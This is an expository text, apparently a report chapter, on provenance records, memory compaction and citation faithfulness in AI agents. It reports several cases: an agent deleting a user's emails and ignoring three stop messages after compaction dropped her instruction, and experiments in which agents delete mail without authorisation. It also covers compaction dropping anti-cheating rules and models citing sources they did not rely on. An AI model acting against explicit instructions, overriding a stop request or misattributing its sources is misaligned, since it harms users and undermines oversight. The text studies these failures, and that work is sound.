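The record must show where each support link came from, because two items can have more than one link between them. The agent might declare that an invoice supports a payment, and a reviewer might read both and agree, so the record holds a declared link and an inferred one. A declared link that no reviewer confirms is a citation error, as the agent's "see message 1" would be in the Leeds case. Support that a reviewer finds but the agent never cited is an attribution gap. If the record stores only "message 1 supports the hold: yes", a reader can't tell whether the agent claimed the support or a reviewer found it.

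The origins of the links also affect where a team should put its resources. Wang and colleagues advise teams that have to explain an agent's actions against logging in ever finer detail. An ordinary log of each step already contains the use and generation links, and extra detail won't add links for support or dependence. They would keep logging at the level of steps and put resources into written rules for judging support and the ability to rerun steps with an item removed. They argue this from their definitions and don't test it on a working system, but it's hard to see how finer logging could supply the missing links.

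### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Wang and colleagues want separate accuracy figures for logged and inferred links, because a combined figure can hide errors in the inferred ones. Suppose a vendor claims that its provenance graphs are 95% accurate. A graph with 100 links might have 90 from the log, all correct, and 10 inferred support links, of which 5 are wrong. If the vendor then logs in finer detail and adds 900 more correct links, the accuracy rises to 99.5%, but half of the support links, which the reviewer needs, are still wrong.

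Even a separate figure for inferred links is hard to produce, because there is often no single correct graph. Annotators can reasonably disagree about how finely to divide a run, or whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. The survey suggests three solutions. Scorers could accept any graph from an agreed set, or score each link separately and give less weight to disputed ones. They could also compare only the smallest graph that explains the output, but this would discard cases where two sources were each sufficient. Wang and colleagues leave the choice open, but they want any score to be reported with the level of agreement between annotators, since no system can meaningfully score higher than that.

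### How far to trust the survey

Wang and colleagues started from 15 well-known works and followed citations backwards and forwards until they had 71. Of these, 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are preprints and 3 are standards or specifications. They report three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, debugging and enforcing safety rules.
- None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the whole chain from sources and tool results through memory to the final answer and any repairs.
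- Descriptions of the systems say little about protecting traces against later alteration.

The second gap is the best supported. The survey derives it from a published table by a fixed rule, and a single released dataset could prove it wrong. No benchmark in the catalogue labels more than one of the nine relations. The third gap is based on what the papers don't report, so some of the systems may have the protections anyway.

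The survey's screening and coding were done jointly, without an independent second coder, so there is no figure for how often another reader would have reached the same ratings. No count was kept of rejected works. A different set of 15 starting works could have produced different results, and the survey warns that a system missing from its tables may still exist. The preprints are concentrated in runtime enforcement, auditing and monitoring, where the survey finds its sharpest gaps.

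### What each note should carry

Besides its links, each note needs a few fields of its own. Here are the original Leeds note and the reviewer's correction.

| Field | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Customer wants all orders held. | Customer wants Leeds shipped now and the other orders held until she confirms. |
| Anchor | Message 1, [26,56) | Message 1, [0,56) |
| Author | Order agent | Reviewer |
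| Model and prompt version | Exact model version, prompt 14 | None |
| Time written | 12 January, 09:30 | 19 January, 14:10 |
| Kind of basis | Summary | Summary, after rereading the source |
| Confidence | High, according to the model | High, according to the reviewer |
| Replaces | Nothing | Note 1, because "the rest" excludes Leeds |

Wang and colleagues recommend a similar set of details for everything an agent writes to its memory. The harness has to save these details when the agent writes the note, because afterwards the note's wording may be all that is left to inspect.

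If the record includes the model and prompt version, the reviewer can look for the same fault elsewhere. If prompt 14 limited notes to five words, she has a likely cause, and she can list every account with a note written under that prompt. PROV can record the prompt as an activity's plan, which is the set of steps that somebody intended the activity to follow. It treats the plan as an entity with its own history because plans change.

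The reviewer can use the kind of basis to decide how to check the note. Wang and colleagues distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions. "Order total £1,500" is an extracted fact, which she can check by finding the figure in the source. "Customer is worried about storage space" is an inference, so she would have to look for what in the message suggests it.

Confidence is the field most likely to mislead. A model's confidence score is another output that needs checking, and the Leeds note could easily have had a high one. The score is useful for deciding which notes to review first only if somebody has checked how often high-scoring notes are right.

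The record must also state who asserted each link. A PROV bundle, which is a named set of provenance statements with its own author and date, can record this. The harness's log can be one bundle and the reviewer's reconstruction of what caused the hold another, so that anyone who doubts the reconstruction can see who made it.

### Adding corrections without overwriting

Note 2, the reviewer's correction, replaces note 1, but the record keeps note 1 because the Leeds step used it. If the correction had overwritten note 1, that step would look faulty.

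Keeping note 1 also lets her find the rest of the damage, because she can follow its links forward to every step that used it and every later note derived from it. If she deletes the note, those links point to nothing.

In PROV, invalidation marks the end of an entity's existence, as when someone destroys a document. Wang and colleagues redefine it for AI agents so that an invalid note stays in the record but no longer counts as a reason for anything. In the Leeds case, the record gains an Invalidate link from the complaint to note 1. If both notes occupy the same slot, such as "current instructions for this account", it also gains an Update link from note 2 to note 1. The harness should then give the agent only note 2, while the reviewer can see both.

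Corrections can also be wrong. If the reviewer misread the message, a third note can replace hers, and a later reader can compare all three with the source.

### A conference auditor that keeps every attempt

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a working system with many of these features. An AI agent checked whether the code submitted with 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference could reproduce their 133 tables and figures. The submitting authors first filled in a checklist that gave the command for each result, the expected output and running time, and any known limits.

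One AI agent, the checker, ran the code for each result on a copy, so the authors' submission stayed unchanged. The system kept the command, the raw output and any code changes for every numbered attempt, and later attempts did not change the earlier records. A second agent, the verifier, reviewed the checker's findings. It wrote its assessment in a separate record, with a reason for each correction, so a reader could compare the assessment with the findings. People decided which requests to send to the authors.

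The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A script prints errors of 0.64 and 0.36 for two models, but the paper reports 0.80 and 0.60. The author explains that the script printed the mean squared error under a heading for its square root, and corrects it. The next run prints 0.80 and 0.60. If that run had overwritten the first, a reader would see matching numbers and a puzzling request to fix them.

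The system also keeps evidence apart from judgement. For each result it records the evidence in three fields: whether the code produced output, what problems the checker found, and whether the output matches the paper. These form the state *S*. The need for action by the authors, *A*, is a separate judgement:

*A* = *q*(*S*, *D*, *B*, *P*)

Here *D* is what the authors declared, *B* is the time and computing budget, *P* is the conference's policy, and *q* is the verifier's decision. The code failed to produce output for 85 of the 133 results, but 68 of those needed no request to the authors. Code can fail for reasons the authors have already declared, such as restricted data, or because a full run would take too long. Of the 48 results where the code did produce output, 3 still needed a request. A system that stored only "ran" or "failed" and sent requests on that basis would have been wrong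 on 71 of the 133 results, by the auditor's own judgements.

The conference sent 20 requests, and all the authors who received one updated their code. The agent then reassessed the submissions and recommended closing 15 of the requests. For 6 of those 15, it had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, without reproducing the result in full. People eventually also closed the 5 requests that the agent had not recommended closing. In one of these 5, the agent had reported missing code, but a reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the submission and withdrew the finding.

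Dong and colleagues later repeated the first audit's procedure three times on the ten papers that had received requests. All three runs used the same model, instructions and materials, though the model differed from the original audit's. The agent judged that 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results needed action. So a team that loses a judgement can't count on recovering it by rerunning the same model, even if the team has recorded the exact version and prompt.

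The record must also contain the rest of the agent's input, because it can affect the results. When the checklists were left blank, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27. For one paper, all three runs with a completed checklist followed the authors' instructions and assembled a table from saved results. One run with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. A reviewer has to know that the completed checklist was in the input to understand why the first three runs missed this.

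The deployment shows that a conference can keep such records at this scale, but not how much they help, because nobody ran the same audit without them. Limited time or resources also prevented full reproduction of about half of the results. The records were incomplete in at least one respect, as the paper gives no token count for the first audit because its token logs were unavailable.

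## What is lost when an agent keeps only its own summaries?

The reviewer could compare the Leeds note with the customer's message because the wholesaler had kept both. An agent that works for a long time often has only the note, because the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. The harness usually sends the history of the run with each model call, so a long history also costs more at every step.

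Agents shorten their history at two points. During a run, the harness can replace part of the model's input with a summary. Developers call this replacement compaction. Between runs, a memory system stores facts or summaries from past conversations so the agent can use them weeks later.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how compaction usually works in coding agents. When the input fills about 90–95% of the context window, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, then discards the old input and continues from the summary. With a 200,000-token window and a 90% trigger, this happens at 180,000 tokens.

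After compaction, the model works from the summary, but the harness may still keep a full log on disk. If it does, a reviewer can find the original message there.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces her posts about it.

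The agent began running commands to delete old mail. A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, then twice more telling it to stop in the next two minutes. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. It is unclear how much mail she lost. Yue wrote of the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

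The explanation is Yue's own, and she wasn't sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after Yue told it to stop in three new messages. To settle the matter, someone would need the exact text the model received after the compaction and a record of whether her later messages reached it.

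### Compaction drops rules more readily than goals

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the provenance survey, reports an experiment based on this case. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act until the user said so. Once its input passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them.

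Of the 100 summaries, 25 kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Restating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Other parts of the summary may explain the remaining deletions. In one session, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

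The same team then planted 15 standing instructions, one at a time, in long chats, tool-using runs and research runs. The compaction methods they tested retained 17% of the instructions on average. Retention was higher in shorter histories, at about 90% in one setting with a 10,000-token history. Many of the long histories were artificial. Each chat history joined about 128 unrelated conversations, which makes a single instruction easy to lose. But in real coding runs, where the instructions came from the original bug reports and feature requests, no method retained more than 28.6%.

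Wang and colleagues had a model extract the user's constraints, then stored them apart from the summary and added them back after compaction. This retained over 90% of the instructions in all three settings. Asking the summariser to take special care of constraints helped less, and retention was still below 40% on the chat histories. The extracted list is itself an annotation, so it can contain misreadings. A harness that has kept the user's message could add back her exact words instead.

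Most of those compactors were small or open-weight models. Salle and colleagues tested larger commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming and research tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The prompt gives three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing by the tenth. These figures come from only two programs, with two runs of each configuration.

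Task scores gave little sign of this loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they hardly changed whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules exist only in its input. They found a similar pattern in recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

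Giving the agent access to its full history didn't raise the scores either. In one version, the harness saved the history to a file before each compaction and noted the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with the file as without it. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 without the file to about 0.24 with it. An agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to search the file for it. The file would be useful to a reviewer who suspects a rule was lost, but the experiment measured only the agents' scores.

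### Lost in writing or missed in searching

Long-term memory systems raise the same problem over weeks or months, and some of them delete the originals. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), which compares its own system with several others, reports that Mem0 replaces old values without keeping a history, Memobase deletes raw messages after processing them, and Zep marks outdated facts as invalid but keeps them. Zhu and Wu are describing their competitors, so these claims are worth checking against the products' current versions.

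A system that writes summaries has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what questions it will need to answer. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the "write-before-query" barrier. In their example, a user mentions a severe peanut allergy and the summary records only "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the agent has no record of the allergy and so can't warn her about it.

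An agent can also give a wrong answer when the fact is still in its memory, because the search didn't find it. *EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces 27 failures of existing memory systems from the original conversation to the answer and describes three in detail.

In one case, the agent was asked what kind of beer McGee's bar serves. The speakers had mentioned a great stout in one session and good lager at McGee's in another. CAM, a system that summarised the conversations in layers, left both "McGee's" and "lager" out of its summary and pruned the detailed entry that contained them. The agent answered "stout and light beers". No search could have found the lager, because it was no longer in memory.

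In another case, the agent was asked who had joined Nate's family in May 2022. CompassMem had correctly stored that Nate introduced his new dog, Max, but its search selected nothing, and the agent replied that the conversation didn't mention it. In the third case, A-Mem had notes of all the gaming equipment John had bought or refurbished, but its search missed the note covering the mouse and the desk, so the answer listed only his headphones.

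These failures need different repairs. A better search would fix the answers about Max and the gaming equipment, but to fix the answer about the beer, someone has to go back to the conversation and write a new memory. A reviewer can tell the failures apart by checking whether the missing fact is in the agent's memory, but she needs the original conversation to know that anyone mentioned lager.

### Keeping every turn and building an index

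Cui and colleagues' EdgeMem system stores every turn of a conversation word for word, with its speaker, date, session and position. Ordinary language software, with no generative model, then tags each turn with the names and keywords in it. These annotations index the text and never replace it.

EdgeMem groups the turns in three ways: by calendar month, by shared name or keyword, and by session, which it calls an episode. Each group can hold any number of turns, and a turn can belong to several groups, a structure known as a hypergraph. When a question arrives, the system selects turns as follows:

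1. **Episode.** It scores each turn by how well its words match the question, and by how well its whole session matches. It takes the best turns together with the ones just before and after them, up to 14 in all.
2. **Shared names.** It adds up to four more turns that share a fairly rare name or keyword with the question, meaning one that occurs in 2 to 10 turns.
3. **Time.** If the question names a month and year, turns from around that time take two of those four places.

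The score in the first step is an average of the two matches:

*ρ*(*t*) = *λ* *r*<sub>turn</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *λ*) *r*<sub>session</sub>(*t*), with *λ* = 0.5

Match scores are scaled so that the best match scores 1, and each turn's final score is the average of its own score and its session's. A turn that scores 0.4 in a session that scores 1.0 gets 0.7, so it ranks above a turn that scores 0.8 in a session that scores 0.2, which gets 0.5. This helps with turns like "Yes, that one", which match almost no question by themselves.

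A model, which the paper calls the reader, then answers from the selected turns. For the question about McGee's, the selected turns included both original turns, and the reader answered "great stout and lager beer".

Cui and colleagues compared EdgeMem with six other systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long synthetic conversations. It has 1,540 questions that the conversations answer and 446 that assume something nobody said. The scores in the table cover only the answerable questions. Each system retrieved its own evidence, and the same reader model answered from it with the same prompt. A stronger model marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer.

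| System | Model tokens to build the memory | Model tokens per question | Score with the shared prompt | Unsupported questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeMem | 0 | 1,000 | 61.01 | 92.57 |
| CompassMem | 1.76 million | 41,348 | 58.70 | 79.28 |
| CAM | 1.27 million | 19,745 | 54.94 | 38.96 |
| MemoryOS | 4.49 million | 5,116 | 47.20 | 75.00 |
| MemGAS | 0.46 million | 3,146 | 44.05 | 74.77 |
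| A-Mem | 11.77 million | 5,857 | 39.74 | 84.68 |
| SeCom | 0.57 million | 1,061 | 38.12 | 75.00 |

EdgeMem's clearest advantage is faster indexing, which took 1.8 minutes on a desktop computer, while A-Mem needed about ten hours of model calls. Its lead in accuracy is much less certain. When each system ran as released, with its own prompt, EdgeMem, CAM and CompassMem were statistically tied. The estimated difference between EdgeMem and CompassMem was 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.61 to 3.30. The paper gives no interval for EdgeMem's 2.31-point lead under the shared prompt. If that lead is about as uncertain, it could be due to chance.

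Keeping and indexing the originals costs far less than having a model write the memory, and on this benchmark it doesn't make the answers worse. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini from July 2024, a small and now old model. A current model might make better use of the original turns, but it might also write better summaries and use them better, so the ranking could change.

### Originals have to be findable

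When Cui and colleagues replaced EdgeMem's index with plain keyword search over the same original turns, it scored 49.74, below CompassMem and CAM, which both rely on memories written by a model. The original turns were still stored, but a stored turn doesn't help if the system can't find it.

Most of the improvement came from the episode step, which raised the score to 58.18. Adding shared names raised it to 60.43, and adding time raised it to 61.01. The text supplied to the reader grew only from 727 to 944 tokens, so the gain came mainly from choosing better turns.

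Reading everything isn't a good substitute for an index either. On LongMemEval-S, a second benchmark with about 115,000 tokens of history per question, a model given the full history scored 50.60. EdgeMem scored 60.00 using 3,202 tokens per question, just below the best system, MemGAS, at 60.20. The results for the other systems come from an earlier paper.

The wholesaler therefore needs more than an archive of every customer email. The agent or a reviewer also needs the emails tagged by customer, order and date, and needs to see the messages just before and after the one that matched a search.

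### The price of refusing to guess

EdgeMem's own prompt requires the reader to use only the supplied evidence, and to reply "Not mentioned in the conversation" if it doesn't contain the answer. With this prompt, EdgeMem refused 92.57% of the unsupported questions. Cui and colleagues added the same refusal sentence to the other systems' prompts, and the best of them, A-Mem, refused 84.68%.

Some of that difference comes from the prompt rather than from keeping the original turns. When the refusal sentence was added to the shared prompt instead of EdgeMem's own, EdgeMem refused 76.35%, less than A-Mem and CompassMem did with their own prompts. Cui and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their prompt's short-answer requirement.

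The strict prompt also made the reader refuse about 430 of the 1,540 questions it should have answered (28.0%), which lowered accuracy by around eight points. The score of 61.01 comes from the shared prompt, which doesn't have the strict prompt's rule, so a developer can't expect both 61.01 and 92.57% from the same setup. Which matters more depends on the work. An order desk might accept many unnecessary "not mentioned" replies, because a clerk can look up the order, while a wrong shipment is expensive to reverse.

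### Summaries with a way back to the source

Other designs keep the summaries, which take little compute to read, and link them to the originals. Their scores can't be compared directly with EdgeMem's, because the papers use different models and grading rules. EdgeMem's answers to the LoCoMo questions scored 61.01 with one grader and 77.86 with a more lenient one.

TierMem, the system described by Zhu and colleagues, stores the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens that never change. Each summary links to the pages that support it. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant summaries, and a small model called a router judges whether they are enough. If they are, the agent answers from them. Otherwise it reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the history in up to three rounds. It can then write what it found into a new summary with its own links,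 though the main tests did not use this feature.

The router learned from examples in which the summary gave a poor answer and the original pages gave a good one. On LoCoMo, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.755 | Not compared here |
| Summaries, with originals when needed | 0.851 | 3,396 |
| Originals every time | 0.873 | 7,398 |

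Zhu and colleagues report using 54.1% fewer input tokens than reading the originals every time would. This figure excludes the 584 input tokens the router uses per question. With those included, the reduction is about 46%, which is still large.

The router consulted the originals for 39.0% of questions. It identified 71.7% of the cases where the summary was inadequate and the originals would have helped. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter, the agent answered from the summary even though the correct text was stored. It is hard for a router to do much better because it has to detect gaps from the summary alone, and a phrase like "dietary preferences" doesn't look incomplete.

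The links from summaries to pages made a smaller difference than the pages themselves. Without the links, the system had to search the whole log, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. The links may be more useful to a reviewer than this drop suggests, because they show her which page to check a summary against. She would still have to find the relevant sentence in a page of 1,000 tokens.

Agent Zero Memory, from the company Zero Labs, builds three memories from a user's conversations and files and keeps the raw sources searchable. The memories are a timeline of events, a graph that links people and projects to those events, and a collection of durable facts from the user's own notes. Each item in them includes its origin, its creation time and a pointer to its evidence. The system runs several searches at once and combines the results.

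Zhu and Wu also impose a "citation lock". The agent may cite only items it opened while answering, and every claim must have support from at least one cited item. If the agent can't meet both conditions, it must decline to answer. They conclude that this structurally excludes fabrication.

That conclusion is too strong. Software can enforce the rule that an agent cites only what it has opened, because it logs what the agent opens. But an opened item, like a verbatim quotation, can fail to support the claim it is cited for. It may also be a summary that misreads its source, as the Leeds note does. The agent would discover that misreading only by following the note's pointer back to the customer's message.

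The company reports that its own product achieved accuracy of 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, which it says beats the best earlier systems by 0.73 and 1.10 points. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much keeping the sources contributed.

*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that see images as well as text. In one example, an agent finds the same backpack on several web pages, with different photographs, prices and stock levels. A text summary might record the price but leave out what the main zipper looks like. If the system saves only the photographs, nothing connects them as pictures of the same backpack.

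The MHG-Mem system extracts facts from each conversation and image, groups the ones about the same object, and writes a history of how that object changed. Each history links to its facts, which link to the original dialogue and images. To answer a question, the agent can start from the history and open the original image if it needs a detail. In a home renovation example, the agent used the history to find that the wall colour under consideration had changed from sage green to terracotta, then checked both colours in the original images.

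Across three benchmarks, MHG-Mem's average score was 8.20 to 9.98 points above the strongest alternative, depending on the underlying model. Access to the originals explains only part of this lead. With the strongest of the three models, the score fell by 3.44 points, from 73.28 to 69.84, when the agent could no longer open the source images and dialogue. It fell by 5.10 points when the agent could no longer choose its own path through the memory. As with EdgeMem, the organisation around the originals affects the answers at least as much as the originals do.

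### Few systems let anyone audit a memory

All these benchmarks measure whether the agent answers correctly. A reviewer also wants to know which memories led to a particular action, and researchers have studied that question much less. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information between sessions, and labels each with the stages of memory it deals with.

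| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 |
| Writing memories | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back decisions based on a bad memory | 27 |

A work can appear in several rows. Ding and colleagues call the counts scoping estimates because they didn't try to cover the whole field. But they used most of their search rounds to look for work on topics such as deletion and rollback, so the shortage of such work is unlikely to be due to a lack of searching. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds, or what resources it takes.

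The survey also finds that corrections and deletions seldom reach everything derived from a memory. If the wholesaler corrects the Leeds note, a monthly summary the agent wrote from it may still describe the customer as wanting everything held. A message the wholesaler must erase can also remain in a summary written before the erasure.

Ding and colleagues attribute the difficulty of auditing to systems' earlier failure to record which notes led to each action and which sources each note came from. If a summary has merged five customers' messages without recording who said what, an auditor can read the current memory but can't trace the hold back to the message that led to it.

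## Does a cited passage show what the agent relied on?

A citation beside an agent's claim can fail in three ways. The passage may not exist, it may exist without supporting the claim, or it may support the claim when the agent actually based it on something else, such as what the model learned in training. The order agent's "Held at the customer's request, see message 1" fails in the second way. But even if the customer had asked for a full hold, her message wouldn't show that the agent held the order because of it.

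### Does the passage exist, and does it support the claim?

Invented sources are the easiest failure to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Readers may encounter more invented sources as models cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 models with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more, so each response contained more invented references, even where the share of fakes hadn't risen. The problem is smaller for an agent that works from stored sources, because a rule like Agent Zero Memory's citation lock can exclude invented ones.

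Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. SourceCheckup, published in 2025, automates this for medical answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier round with five models and 1,200 questions. The pipeline splits each answer into statements, and a model checks each statement against the sources the answer gave. That model agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, summarises SourceCheckup's main finding that working links did not ensure that sources fully supported the answers, even when the model had retrieved those sources.

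### Scoring support with recall and precision

Most measurements of support go back to a standard called "attributable to identified sources", from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement meets the standard if it is true based solely on the sources it cites. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores this automatically. It uses a model *φ* that reads a passage and a statement and returns 1 if the statement follows from the passage, and 0 otherwise.

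**Citation recall** is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited passages. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and *φ* returns 1 for all its cited passages joined together.

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation counts as useful if the statement it is attached to has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement just as well without it.

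Suppose the agent sends a manager this report about the customer:

| Statement | Citations | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| She has three open orders. | Order list | Yes |
| She wants the orders other than Leeds held until she confirms. | Message 1 | Yes |
| The Leeds order contains 40 boxes. | Order record; delivery terms | Yes, from the order record alone |
| She asked us to hold the Leeds order. | Message 1 | No |

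Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. There are five citations. The delivery terms score 0 because they are irrelevant, and the last citation scores 0 because its statement lacks support, so precision is 3/5 = 0.6.

Both scores are averages, so a report can score well even when its most important sentence is wrong, as it is here. Precision also undervalues partial support. If the third statement had said "40 boxes, worth £1,500", with the order record confirming both facts and an invoice confirming only the price, the invoice would count as irrelevant. More importantly, the scores would be the same whether the agent read the order record first or guessed 40 and found the record afterwards.

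### Citations added after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany probably knows the answer already, so it may write "Berlin" from memory and then cite whichever document mentions Berlin. They call this post-rationalisation. The citation may be correct, but a reader can't tell by looking at it whether the model relied on the document.

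To test for this, they had Command R+, a model its maker trained to answer with citations, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words of each answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for those words, and asked again. The altered passage contained a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" but no facts about it. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant one the model had previously left uncited. When it was a random passage, the model cited it 12% of the time, in 116 of the 936 reruns that reproduced the original statement.

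In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. This happened with 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the models differ and Wallat and colleagues counted only reruns that repeated the original statement.

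The control matters because a raw count can mislead. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan chose to doctor passages that the answer already cited for something else. The chosen passage therefore appeared among the citations in every case when nothing had been planted, compared with 79% to 90% of cases when it had been doctored.

They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one of the four question sets. The reward depended on the answer and, for one agent, on steps in its search, so it did not penalize wrong citations.

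Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model in the planting test may have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer from the passages and the doctored passage did contain the words. Either way, the citation shows where a reader can find the wording but doesn't establish where the answer came from.

### Altering a source and running again

A more direct test is to change the fact in the passage, such as a date from 2016 to 2029, and ask the question again. If the model answers 2029, it used the passage, and if it still answers 2016, it used its memory or some other source.

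*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applied this test to six small open-weight models. Among claims with a clear result, 1.2% to 15.7% came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as claims from the passages.

The share of claims that come from memory depends heavily on how the passage is edited. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An early version of the test left the original date in some passage titles, where the model could still read it, and this roughly doubled the measured rates. Anyone who runs the same test on an agent has to change every copy of the fact, including those in subject lines, file names and the agent's own notes.

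Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an automatic support checker could identify the claims that came from memory, and it did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the support check. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but the experiment doesn't really test it. The edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a competent checker should have flagged those claims as unsupported, and this one didn't do so reliably.

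### Removing a source

The simplest test is to delete a source and see what changes. If the wholesaler reruns the Leeds step without the note and the agent ships the order, the note influenced the hold.

*ProvenAI* (2026) applies this to a question about two film directors, with ten documents in the input. The answer cited exactly the two documents it should have, so it got a perfect score on an ordinary citation check. But removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, and it counts a document as influential even if removing it changes only the citations, so it shows only that the cited documents and the influential ones can differ.

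Deleting a passage can also fail to reveal that the agent relied on it. If a note and an account summary both say that the customer wants everything held, removing only one may change nothing, as with the travel agency's two boat trips. The reviewer has to remove both together, so she first has to know that they say the same thing.

### Changing only the stated origin

An agent may treat the same sentence differently depending on whether it comes from a customer or an unknown website. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this with 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next tool call. Each task had rules about which sources could be used for which parts of the call. In an email task, for instance, the agent is allowed to take the recipient from a trusted directory but not from an old address in memory.

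They added one statement to the input and changed only its label, from a trusted current source to an untrusted external one. Changing the label altered the tool or the value under test in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the correct choice, and in 1.7% when it supported that choice. Marking a contradicting statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of choices and made 1.2% incorrect. The rate of change for contradicting statements ranged from 0.8% to 15.0% across the five models. Since the label can change the action, the source record has to include any label the harness showed the model.

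Liao and colleagues also removed evidence in two stages. In one task, a passenger had authorised two bags, while an old preference in the agent's memory was for four. Given the full input, Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When they removed the authorisation, it chose four. When they removed the old preference as well, it chose two again. The choice went from right to wrong and back to right in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons.

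A reviewer who deleted only the old preference from the full input would probably have seen no change and concluded that the preference was harmless. But it determined the result once the better evidence was missing, which could happen if a search failed or compaction dropped a message.

These percentages don't measure how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, and removing the authorisation can leave the right answer unclear. The source labels were also plain text in the prompt, so the test doesn't show how agents treat material that actually arrives through different tools.

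### Why reruns are only approximate

A rerun can test what the agent would do with a different input, but it can't recreate the original run exactly. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs, as *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* points out. Its tests used commercial web interfaces, which hide the system prompt and the setting that controls the randomness. The provider may also have replaced the model since the original run.

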